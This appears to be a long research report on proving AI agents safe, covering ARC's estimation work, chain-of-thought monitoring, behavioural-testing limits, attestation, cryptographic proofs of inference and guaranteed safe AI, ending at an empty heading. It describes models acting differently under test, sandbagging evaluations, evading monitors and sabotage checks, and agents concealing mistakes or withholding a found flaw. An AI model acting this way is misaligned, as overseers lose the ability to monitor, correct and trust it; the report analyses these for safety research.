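The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to estimate from a network's weights how often the network would cause a catastrophe, and then train it to lower that estimate. One of its researchers explains the approach in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* with an example about prime factors. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 520 of 1,000 checked numbers score +1 and 480 score −1, sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC's kind of estimator uses an average of 0 for the unchecked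 numbers, so it gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

The estimator works without assuming that unchecked cases resemble the checked ones. That would be useful for a network that behaves well whenever someone tests it, because good test results alone would not lower the estimated risk.

So far, ARC's strongest results concern much simpler objects. One algorithm estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a basic network without attention, more efficiently than sampling does. This advantage holds on average over networks with random weights, but training gives weights structure that can make the independence assumptions false. ARC has no general way to find this structure and, by the same researcher's account, does not fully understand a single non-trivial example. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes earlier work in which methods that looked inside a model beat simple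 sampling, but the team has since turned to simpler, randomly initialised networks.

Someone could also disguise a network's structure. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to rewrite a program so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs, and the same would apply to a network. ARC therefore plans to watch networks during training and record structure as it forms. A gate that receives only the finished weights could not do this.

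Mechanistic anomaly detection, which is meant to catch a network producing a good-looking output for the wrong reason, would come closest to certifying a motive. ARC has largely set it aside for now, and nobody has managed to state it as a precise mathematical conjecture. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, the director sees a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

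Even a successful estimator would be a poor basis for a token. A heuristic estimate can change when someone adds a relevant fact, whereas a valid proof stays valid regardless of new information. An untrusted agent could therefore supply arguments that lower its estimated risk and omit any that raise it. The gate would have to search for the missing arguments itself, whereas with proofs it can leave the search to the agent.

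### Written reasoning

Many agents write out a chain of thought before they act, and this text looks far easier to check than the neural network that produced it. For example, an agent might write that run7.log is in /scratch, belongs to the right user and has not changed for forty days, and conclude that the rules allow its deletion. Someone could translate this argument into Lean, and the proof checker would accept it.

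The proof would show that the conclusion follows from the premises. But the agent may have decided to delete the file before it found the argument. To show that the argument affected the decision, someone would have to prove a fact about the network, such as that the agent would have kept the file if the text had said "ten days". Researchers can test this in a single case by editing the text and running the agent again. A proof for every possible text would run into the same problems as any other proof about a large network.

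*Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) proposes a design in which an agent whose action looks suspicious has to explain why it chose that action, and the system signs and stores the explanation. The signature is evidence that the agent gave this explanation, but not that the explanation is true, because an agent that is hiding a mistake can give a false one.

A chain of thought can still help a monitor catch misbehaviour if the model writes down something incriminating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is less likely to do this than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at controlling what it writes. Forkast, citing OpenAI's more detailed system card, gives control figures of 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes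 escaped detection on sabotage tasks.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and in its alignment tests Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also notes that most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it instructed the model to evade. But the system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that monitorability decreased on OpenAI's standard tests.

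These tests measure whether the text contains enough information to catch misbehaviour. A proof about motives would need more, because a model can reveal enough to be caught and still leave out some of its reasons. If even incriminating facts are now less likely to appear, there is little reason to treat the text as a full record of why the model acted.

An agent's architecture may make its reasoning harder to reach with a proof, because a proof about a model's words covers less when the model computes more between them. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing the next word. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer follow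 a model's reasoning at all.

A gate that required acceptable reasoning could also make what the agent writes less reliable. Developers who trained an agent on tasks behind such a gate would reward it for writing whatever passes, whether or not that was its real reasoning. *Returning to ARC* similarly warns that when developers penalise bad behaviour, a model may learn to avoid the penalty rather than the behaviour.

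### What tests of behaviour can establish

If neither the network nor its text reveals an agent's aims, its conduct might. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that tests of behaviour alone cannot separate an aligned system from a misaligned one under three assumptions:

- Evaluators see the agent's behaviour in only finitely many situations.
- The agent can act differently when it notices signs of a test.
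- Some aligned system and some misaligned system behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere.

Every possible test result then has the same probability for both systems, so no analysis of the results can tell them apart. The proof takes only a few lines because the last assumption is that the two systems match wherever they are observed. Its importance depends on whether such pairs exist in practice.

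Santos-Grueiro gives a simulated example in which an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. Guardrails are always present in testing, but only half the time in deployment. One agent avoids the lava regardless, while another takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 runs per setting, the first agent's failure rate was 0.009% in testing and 0.024% in deployment, while the second's rose from 0.008% to 48.4%.

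To show that a language model can behave this way, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B to output a "refuse" label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when they announced real use. On new questions with the same announcements, the model always gave the correct label. With reworded announcements, it did so in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and about two thirds of its outputs contained no valid label. The model had apparently learned to react to particular phrases rather than recognise a test. The experiment shows that such a model can exist, but because the training taught the switch directly, it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one.

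Evaluators can attack the second assumption by making tests look like real use. Let I measure how much the agent's observations reveal about whether it is in a test, from 0 for nothing to about 0.69 for complete certainty. Santos-Grueiro proves that the probability of any action can differ between tests and use by at most

√(2I).

If nothing leaks, there is no difference. For this formula to guarantee a difference of at most one in a thousand, the leak (I) must be no more than 0.0000005. Even with no leak, a finite number of tests can miss something the agent does very rarely.

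Santos-Grueiro suggests recording internal states as well as outputs, which could distinguish systems that act alike but compute differently. Recordings made only during tests could still miss the cause of bad behaviour, because it may stay inactive until the signs of a test disappear. A proof from the weights would avoid this problem, since it can cover situations that nobody has tested.

The theorem limits what people can infer about an agent, but not what they can prevent it from doing. A gate checks each action when the agent proposes it, so it doesn't have to predict how the agent will behave in an untested situation.

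### Effects and motives

This suggests that proofs about effects make proofs about motives unnecessary. If people want to keep records of an agent's mistakes, they can add a rule that nobody may delete the log of a failed run for a year. The gate will then block the deletion of run7.log whatever the agent's reason, and nobody has to interpret the network. The gate would still be needed even with a proof of good motives, because a well-meaning agent can delete the wrong file.

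The argument holds for harms the rules anticipate. Suppose that one in a million of the actions a gate permits is harmful because the specification or the world model leaves something out. An agent that chooses among permitted actions for ordinary reasons will seldom pick a harmful one, but an agent that is trying to cause harm can search for one and submit it with a valid proof. The same theorem covers both agents, though the second is far more dangerous. If the rules have any gaps, the risk from a gated agent therefore depends on what it is trying to do.

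An agent can also do harm by changing what people believe. Suppose managers will decide whether to continue a project based on an agent's report. A rule that the managers must be satisfied with the outcome does not distinguish an agent that improves the project from one that only makes it look successful. The Alignment Research Center researcher considers telling these apart a real technical problem and the most neglected part of the centre's agenda.

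Proofs about effects are weakest when the harm comes from something the agent fails to do. An agent that reviews code can notice a security flaw and report that it found none. Opening the files and writing the report are both permitted, and neither changes the code. The gate could require the agent to report every flaw in the code, but then the gate would need its own way to find the flaws. If the gate instead required the agent to report every flaw it notices, the proof would have to cover what the agent noticed.

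## Cryptographic evidence of what an agent ran

Cryptographers can prove which software produced an agent's decision, though nobody can yet prove why the agent acted. This is useful when the agent runs on somebody else's computer. A company might approve an agent after outside experts have tested its model, and the provider could later switch to a cheaper model or turn off a safety filter without the company noticing. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which version of a model is running as both tractable and commercially useful, because auditors could then tell whether their test results still apply.

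The evidence can come from trusted hardware, which signs a statement about the program it runs, or from a mathematical proof about the computation.

### Attestation from trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from all other software on the machine. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* uses one to show that a public safety filter, or guardrail, checked a private agent's response. It works as follows:

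1. The developer publishes a wrapper program f, which contains the guardrail and passes the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls through it.
2. The hardware loads f and computes a fingerprint m of its code. The developer then loads the private agent, which the fingerprint does not cover.
3. A user sends a request x, and f runs the agent behind the guardrail to produce a response r.
4. The hardware signs a document that contains m and d = Hash(x, r).
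5. The user works out the expected m from the public code and the expected d from x and r, compares both with the document, and checks the signature against the hardware platform's public key.

In simulated attacks, these checks caught all 10 changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 changes to the signed document and all 100 changes to the response. The test agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, running on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The trusted environment made responses and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower. Signing took another tenth of a second, and the user's check took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server that could run the agent.

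In these tests, the models ran outside the trusted environment, and f reached them over the internet. The agent used GPT-5.1, and one guardrail used Llama Guard 3, which classifies text as safe or unsafe. The attestation therefore shows that f sent the text to a certain service and acted on the reply, but the user has to trust the service to run the right model.

The guardrail can also be wrong. Llama Guard 3 recognised only 54% of the unsafe content in the tests, and a malicious developer can study the public guardrail to find wording that gets past it. If the private agent can run commands inside the trusted environment, it may be able to bypass the guardrail, which would break complete mediation. *Proof-of-Guardrail* warns that such evidence is not proof of safety, and gives the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting valid attestations.

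Developers could also run the model inside trusted hardware. Anthropic has published an early sketch of such a design, called confidential inference. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation moves trust to the chip maker. Anyone relying on an attestation must then trust the maker's signing keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from signs such as timing. Anyone who extracted a signing key could forge attestations for any program.

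### Proving that a model produced an answer

A cryptographic proof of inference does not require trust in the hardware. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a recent system whose proofs show that y = F(W, x, r), where F is the calculation the model performs, W its weights, x the prompt, r a random seed and y the answer. The main steps are:

1. The provider converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, so that every rounding step has exactly one correct result.
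2. The provider publishes a commitment to W, a short fingerprint that would change if any weight changed.
3. The client sends x, and the provider computes y. The seed r comes partly from the client, so that the provider cannot choose a convenient one.
4. The provider commits to the intermediate results of the computation and proves that they fit together. The proof depends on random challenges, which the provider has to compute by hashing everything it has committed to so far. This prevents it from choosing easy ones.
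5. The client checks the proof against x, y, r and the published commitment, without needing the weights.

A neural network mostly adds up products, so most of step 4 consists of showing that large sums are correct. The sumcheck protocol does this without requiring the verifier to add up the terms. Suppose the terms are the values of

g(a, b) = 3a + 2ab + 1,

where a and b can each be 0 or 1, and the prover claims that the four values add up to 12.

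1. The prover sends h(a) = g(a, 0) + g(a, 1) = 8a + 2. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 12 and picks a random value for a, say 5, which gives h(5) = 42.
2. The prover sends k(b) = g(5, b) = 10b + 16. The verifier checks that k(0) + k(1) = 42 and picks a random value for b, say 7, which gives k(7) = 86.
3. The verifier checks that g(5, 7) is also 86.

If the prover claimed a total of 13, it would have to send a false h. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false h would almost certainly give the wrong value at the verifier's random choice. The prover would then need to send a false k to match, and the last check would expose it. Each round handles one variable, so a sum of a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds. Sable draws the verifier's random choices from about 2¹²⁴ possible values.

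For speed, Sable keeps only each number's remainder after division by the prime 2,130,706,433. Without further checks, a cheating prover could replace a result of 5 with 2,130,706,438, because both leave the same remainder. Solberg therefore proves limits on the size of every quantity.

Sable's proofs are not strictly zero-knowledge, because each one reveals a little about the computation. About 19,000 of them would be enough to reconstruct the weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, does hide the weights.

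### The cost of one decision

Here, a "token" is one of the word pieces that a language model reads and writes, not a proof-of-alignment token. The table's results for Sable come from Solberg, and those for FlashProve come from Solberg and from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Each proving time is for a single graphics processor (GPU), but the two systems used different GPUs. The share for 1,000 tokens is the proving time divided by the number of tokens, times 1,000.

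| System and model | Parameters | Tokens | Proving time | Share for 1,000 tokens | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 22.6 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 16,384 | 397.5 s | 24.3 s | 345.7 MiB | 40 s |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion, 3.3 billion active | 4,096 | 84.7 s | 20.7 s | 106.2 MiB | 20 s |
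| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion, about 17 billion active | 24 requests of 1,024 | 223 s | 9.1 s | 18.8 MB per request | 17 s |

Earlier systems were much slower. zkLLM, from 2024, took 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 392 seconds per 1,000 tokens, although on an older GPU. Its proofs are far smaller, at 183 kB for a 7-billion-parameter model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second with another model, or 13 to 19 seconds per 1,000 tokens, but has not published its code. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that without a GPU, even a model with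 0.27 billion parameters managed only 57.1 tokens per minute, or 17.5 minutes per 1,000 tokens.

The share for 1,000 tokens understates the cost of an agent's decision, because the proof also has to cover everything the agent read. If the agent reads 3,096 tokens and generates 1,000, Sable's proof takes about 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents at a public GPU price of $2.50 an hour. If the agent reads 15,384 tokens and generates 1,000, the proof takes 6.6 minutes and costs 28 cents. Solberg's test runs generated only 16 tokens each, but the cost depends almost entirely on the total length. A sequence of 32,000 tokens, which an agent can easily reach by opening a few long files, exceeded the GPU's memory.

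FlashProve's figure of nine seconds is a share of a batch that takes 223 seconds, so a single request may have to wait much longer. Its window holds 1,024 tokens, so a decision of 1,000 tokens leaves room for a prompt of only 24. In the main benchmark, each proof checked only one generated token, although Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that checking every token in the reply made no measurable difference to the speed. The provider also needs 39 minutes to commit to the weights, which it must do about once every 16 million requests.

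These delays make it hard to require such a proof before every action. In the deletion example, the permission to delete run7.log expired one minute after the request, so Sable's proof would arrive too late even without counting the time to check it. The agent could instead act at once and the provider could supply the proof later, but then the proof would be evidence for an audit and could not block the action.

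Proving every decision would also require a great deal of hardware. For Qwen2.5-32B, a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same answer with Solberg's own software, and about 90 times as long as computing it with a fast conventional system. Help Net Security reports a factor of 72 to 94 for FlashProve. A provider could prove a random 1% of decisions with roughly as much computation as it takes to serve them all, but a single bad decision would have a 99% chance of going unchecked.

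### The model in the proof and the model in use

Providers normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, so the whole-number version in the proof is a different model. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B ranks a different next token first than the original does at 13.7% of positions in a test text, and it scores 81.8% on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, compared with 83.2% for the original. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from conventional inference matched the top-ranked token of FlashProve's model at every position. An honest provider that serves the original model therefore often can't produce a valid proof. If it serves the whole-number version, earlier safety tests of the original may not apply.

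Song proposes to leave the original model in place and check random parts of its computation. The provider commits to a record of the computation, and the proof covers only k randomly chosen pieces, each of which must be correct to within rounding error. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, the probability that every piece passes is

(1 − σ)ᵏ.

For σ = ½ and k = 105, a cheat's chance of success is 2⁻¹⁰⁵ per attempt, so a cheat is very unlikely to succeed even after 2⁶⁴ attempts. Among Song's complete tests of this kind of proof with reported times, the largest used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds.

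The guarantee does not cover smaller amounts of cheating. At Song's default settings, a provider could skip almost half the computation, or replace almost half the generated tokens, in every response. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes over six times as many samples and still allows 99 replaced tokens in a response of 1,000. This is good enough for Song's main aim of catching providers that save money by running a cheaper model, but not for verifying an agent's decision, because changing one word, such as "keep" to "delete", can reverse it.

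Checking random layers has the same weakness. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a single run of this method on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which has 80 layers. If one layer were wrong and the verifier checked eight at random, it would find the fault only 10% of the time.

Full proofs avoid this gap, but the software that checks them may have bugs. The FlashProve team used Lean to prove its protocol sound. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements the theorem covers. The fast verifier for everyday use has no such proof, although it agreed with the slow one on every test. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so people still have to compare them.

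Even a perfect proof of inference covers only the step from prompt to output. If the travel agent's model obeys the email about the fake visa office, the proof will still be valid, because the committed model did produce that request from that prompt.

### Signed records and draft formats

Some schemes use cryptography to preserve the evidence for a decision instead of proving that a model ran. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, combine a signed record with a formal proof, and call the result proof-carrying output. An authority publishes a rule φ that a computer can always decide, and an answer y to signed inputs x complies exactly when

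φ(x, y) = 1.

The AI system supplies a proof that its answer complies with the rule, and an independent program checks the proof. Before acting on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the question, rule, answer, proof, checker's version and time in a ledger that nobody can edit afterwards. The commitment hides these details until the user opens it for an audit. The user therefore cannot later substitute a different proof or claim to have checked the answer earlier than they did.

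Avni and colleagues demonstrate the scheme on tax calculations, self-driving cars and recommendations. Suppose the tax is 20% of income above 10,000 euros and a signed wage statement shows 50,000 euros. A calculated tax of 8,000 euros complies with the rule. If the taxpayer leaves out a wage statement from a second job, 8,000 euros still complies and the proof is still valid. Avni and colleagues state that the scheme does not check whether the inputs are authentic or the rule is correct.

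*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* uses "proof" to mean a record of approvals and receipts that an auditor can replay. The process has five checkpoints: deciding whether the action is admissible, opening a record, noting the agent's assumptions, obtaining any approval, and recording the outcome. The record also includes a class for how enforceable the approval was. In the strongest class, the system can pause the action before it has any effect. In the "observe only" class, the evidence arrives after the action, so the record can be complete even if nobody had a chance to stop the action.

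The evaluation used 96 recorded traces, expanded from 24 test cases. Removing the part that protects records against tampering made the proofs unstable but did not change which actions went to review. This fits its purpose, which is to protect the history of a decision rather than improve the decision.

Two proposals define formats that other developers could adopt, but neither is a standard. In the forum draft *ERC*, the solver Z3 checks each certificate against two fixed rules before the certificate is recorded on a blockchain. The draft reports that its developers' system has indexed more than 1,772 agents, with two in live use. Recording a certificate on a blockchain makes it hard to alter later, but does not show that the facts Z3 received were true.

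*Proof-of-Behavior Protocol for Autonomous AI Agents* (Dembowski, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for each action. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. No IETF group has adopted it, and it was due to expire on 22 October 2026 unless renewed.

Under Dembowski's protocol, a policy gate first allows or denies the action. A denial goes into the log before the agent receives an error. If the gate allows the action, the system opens a pending receipt, runs the action, and then adds the result and signs the receipt. Each receipt contains a fingerprint of the policy and of the previous receipt:

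previous fingerprint in receipt n = SHA-256(receipt n − 1).

Altering an old receipt changes its fingerprint, so it no longer matches the copy stored in the next receipt. But whoever holds the signing key can rewrite the entire chain, so Dembowski recommends publishing fingerprints elsewhere at regular intervals or having a separate service also sign each receipt. Dembowski also acknowledges that an agent could bypass the gate by starting a chain with no policy. A chain also cannot show actions that were never recorded, such as a deletion through an unmonitored command line.

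### A valid proof of a wrong verdict

*The First Zero-Knowledge Proof of AI Safety Judgment*, by Garden, describes a commercial monitor from Mnemom that attaches a cryptographic proof to its verdicts. A language model reads the agent's reasoning and lists any concerns. A short program then applies fixed rules to the list and returns "clear", "review needed" or "boundary violation". The proof covers only this short program, so it costs about half a cent.

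Garden justified this choice by estimating that proving the language model's own computation would cost at least $1,000. Sable's price of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens has since removed most of that cost difference, at least for models of its size.

The monitor proves every "boundary violation" verdict and a random 10% of the others. But a dishonest operator would have most reason to falsify "clear" verdicts, and a single false one has a 90% chance of going unproven.

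But a proof for every verdict would not make the verdicts correct. Suppose the rules return "boundary violation" if any concern has a severity of 8 or more out of 10, "review needed" if the highest is between 4 and 7, and "clear" otherwise. The agent trying to delete run7.log to hide its mistake writes only that the file is old enough to delete. A perfect monitor would report concealment with a severity of 9, so the rules would return "boundary violation". The real monitor detects nothing and passes on an empty list, so the rules return "clear".

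The rules turn an empty list into "clear", and the proof correctly shows that they did. The signature is genuine, and the fingerprints confirm that nobody changed the list, the verdict or the order of the records. The certificate passes every check even though the verdict is wrong. Garden acknowledges that the proof does not show the model's observations to be right. Proving that the language model ran as claimed would not correct the error either, because it would show only that this model reported no concerns when given this text.

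## From a proved statement to safety in the world

Like the monitor's "clear" verdict, a proof about an action's effects can fail because it depends on information that somebody supplied. In the deletion example, the missing information was that folders can be links. The value of a token therefore depends on how good world models and specifications can be. Some theory addresses this question, and there is a longer record of what has happened to verified software in use.

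### World models, specifications and verifiers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) generalised Tegmark and Omohundro's plan into a family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI. In these approaches, a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that an AI system meets its safety specification according to a world model. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of allowing too many outcomes. Ideally, society would decide the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation.

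The guarantee can be a proof that harm never happens or an upper limit on its probability. It can cover the whole AI system or only its output, so a proof-of-alignment token would belong to this family.

Suppose a controller fills a water tank that overflows at 12 metres. According to the world model, the level rises by at most 1 metre a minute while the inlet is open and does not rise while it is closed. The controller checks the level every minute and closes the inlet if the level is above 9 metres. The specification is that the tank never overflows. If the level is at most 9 metres, it will be at most 10 a minute later. If it is between 9 and 10, the controller closes the inlet and the level does not rise. A level that starts at or below 10 metres therefore never goes above 10.

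This conclusion is certain for the modelled tank. A real tank can still overflow if the inlet valve sticks open, because the world model assumes that the valve closes. The tank could also leak contaminated water through its floor while the proof remains valid, because the specification was too narrow to cover leaks.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The three scales are separate, so level 4 in one column is not equivalent to level 4 in another.

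| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained simulator that nobody can interpret | Judgements of a group of people | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Ordinary language that an AI system interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few tractable properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
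| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logical formulas with learned components for human concepts | Automated search for failures, guided by the system's outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, also guided by internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
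| 7 | | Everything people might want in every context | Such a search, also guided by internal states |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

The deletion token would combine a level 9 verifier with a level 3 specification, since it proves that a deletion obeys a few hand-written rules. The travel contract, which treats a language model's hotel ratings as true, is closer to a level 4 specification. Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees, but a better verifier cannot fix an incomplete rule.

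To support using theory as well as testing, they point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the modern rate is below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for modelling but a weaker one for formal proof, because engineers achieved the improvement with approximate calculations, safety margins and inspections.

### How accurate the model has to be

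A proof based on an imperfect model can still be useful if people know how often the model is wrong. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, and a proof covers n steps. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the system will stay within its specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − δ)ⁿ.

For a thousand steps, this is 99.9% if δ is one in a million, but only 37% if δ is one in a thousand.

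Nobody can estimate δ just by watching ordinary agents, because an agent that looks for gaps in the model will choose actions for which the model is wrong more often. The limit has to hold for every action in every situation. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) shows how demanding this requirement can be.

They consider an AI system that makes decisions for a society, such as setting tax rates. They call it aligned if it always chooses actions that maximise expected future welfare, with welfare t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ (γ < 1). The effects of a tax aren't known in advance, so the system uses an estimated world model to generate possible outcomes and surveys a sample of people on how satisfied they would be with each. Its policy is approximately aligned if expected welfare is within ε of the best achievable.

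Write P for the true probabilities of what follows an action, P̂ for the model's probabilities, and W for the difference between the highest and lowest possible total welfare. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that a computer can find an approximately aligned policy if, even for the state and action where the model is worst,

D(P ‖ P̂) < ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8W²).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

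If people accept a loss of 10% of W and γ is 0.9, the limit is 0.000000125. For an outcome with a true probability of 50%, the model's estimate then has to be between about 49.975% and 50.025%. Estimating a probability that precisely from experience would take about four million trials of the same action in the same situation, and no government can try a tax that many times. If γ is 0.99, which gives the distant future more weight, the limit is 10,000 times smaller.

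The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a worse model might also be enough. But it matters for any token that D is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that can happen. A file-system model without folder links therefore fails the condition however accurate it is about everything else.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer recognise that the condition is hard to meet in practice, so they also propose a weaker aim. A filter would block any action that might lead to a state from which even the best policy could not produce a satisfactory result. It would work with any agent, including one nobody can interpret, and would tolerate mistakes that people can later correct. The requirement that a drone always have a safe next move serves a similar purpose.

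But the filter still has to predict which mistakes people can correct. Suppose the model estimates that a tax cut will leave enough money in a country's emergency reserve, so the filter certifies the cut as safe. If the model omits bank runs, one could still empty the reserve. The guarantee also depends on Berdoz and Wattenhofer's assumption that people's preferences stay the same.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

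Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone will soon have adequate models of the most serious dangers. The underlying objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world itself. For example, before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal verification tool to check that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. The tool did not check the parachute, the transistors or the landing itself.

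About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%. Dickson adds that despite heavy investment in self-driving cars, no one has proved that they will not crash.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. It can also include its own uncertainty. This is a fair defence of modelling, but they concede much of Dickson's point, because the result is then an estimate that depends on the assumed uncertainty. Dickson objects to advocates promising guarantees, not to estimates as such.

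Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To predict what a new virus would do to a person, a computer would have to simulate the virus and the body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly objects that biologists do not know what much of human RNA does.

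A commenter on Dickson's post called this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues also propose much narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. Such a machine needs no model of the human body, but it would not stop somebody from making a dangerous virus that isn't on the list. The objection still applies to a broader proposal that Dickson quotes from the same paper, which is to keep the "risk of harmful applications" of a synthesised sequence below a conservative limit.

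A model can sometimes avoid the complexity by allowing for everything a person might do. Suppose a household robot moves at up to 1 metre a second and takes at most a second to stop. In the model, people can walk in any direction at up to 1.5 metres a second, so the gap between the robot and a person can shrink by at most 2.5 metres before the robot stops. If the robot starts braking when a person is 3 metres away, it can prove that it will stop before they touch, without predicting what the person will do. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for human behaviour.

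It works because the specification concerns distance. Dickson's other example is a chatbot whose answers might spread misinformation. If we had to allow for everything a reader might do with an answer, we would rule out nearly every answer, since somebody could quote even a true statement misleadingly. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model.

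Even a perfect model needs data about the present state of the world. Dickson notes that researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the laws of physics do not determine whether a molecule is poisonous without facts about human cells, which they say must be inferred cautiously from observations. Dickson objects that the paper does not discuss the problem further or propose a solution. The objection is much weaker for a file system, because the gate can read a file's owner, folder and date directly.

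Dickson argues that the absence of examples is also evidence, because a proof that a drone cannot crash would be worth a lot of money, and somebody would have produced one if it were practical. Advocates respond that formal methods have been rare partly because skilled labour is expensive, and that AI is removing this cost. Dalrymple and colleagues propose training an AI system only on mathematics and computer science, so that it could write proofs without learning much about the outside world.

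Dickson expects advances in AI to help only after the dangers have arrived. Even if proofs became easier to produce, the other objections would remain, because a theorem prover cannot discover what a virus does to human cells without experimental data.

### ARIA's change of plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has been developing many of these ideas through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple founded. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its decisions.

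In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems to work with its tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so general models would probably learn the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved £18 million to its mathematical tools. It later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems but let existing projects finish.

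ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives a further reason for the second cancellation. The programme had assumed that developers might not openly release the most dangerous AI systems, which ARIA now considers false. A gatekeeper cannot protect anyone from a person who downloads a model and runs it without one. In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann also judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. Rapid progress in AI has therefore partly answered Dickson's doubt about who will write the proofs, but it has also made it harder to enforce a requirement for them.

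Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple is its technical adviser. The programme's main application is cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. According to the essay *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, the teams work in eight-week sprints so they can keep adjusting their ambitions. The programme is due to end in 2027.

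Software suits formal proof better than biology does, because people define its rules. ARIA still names some physical systems as possible demonstrations, including energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials. For these systems, Ammann wants AI to search for certificates that a small program can check, like the 10-metre limit for the water tank. Some certificates would be small neural networks, for systems too complicated for anyone to write a certificate by hand.

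### Where verified software has failed

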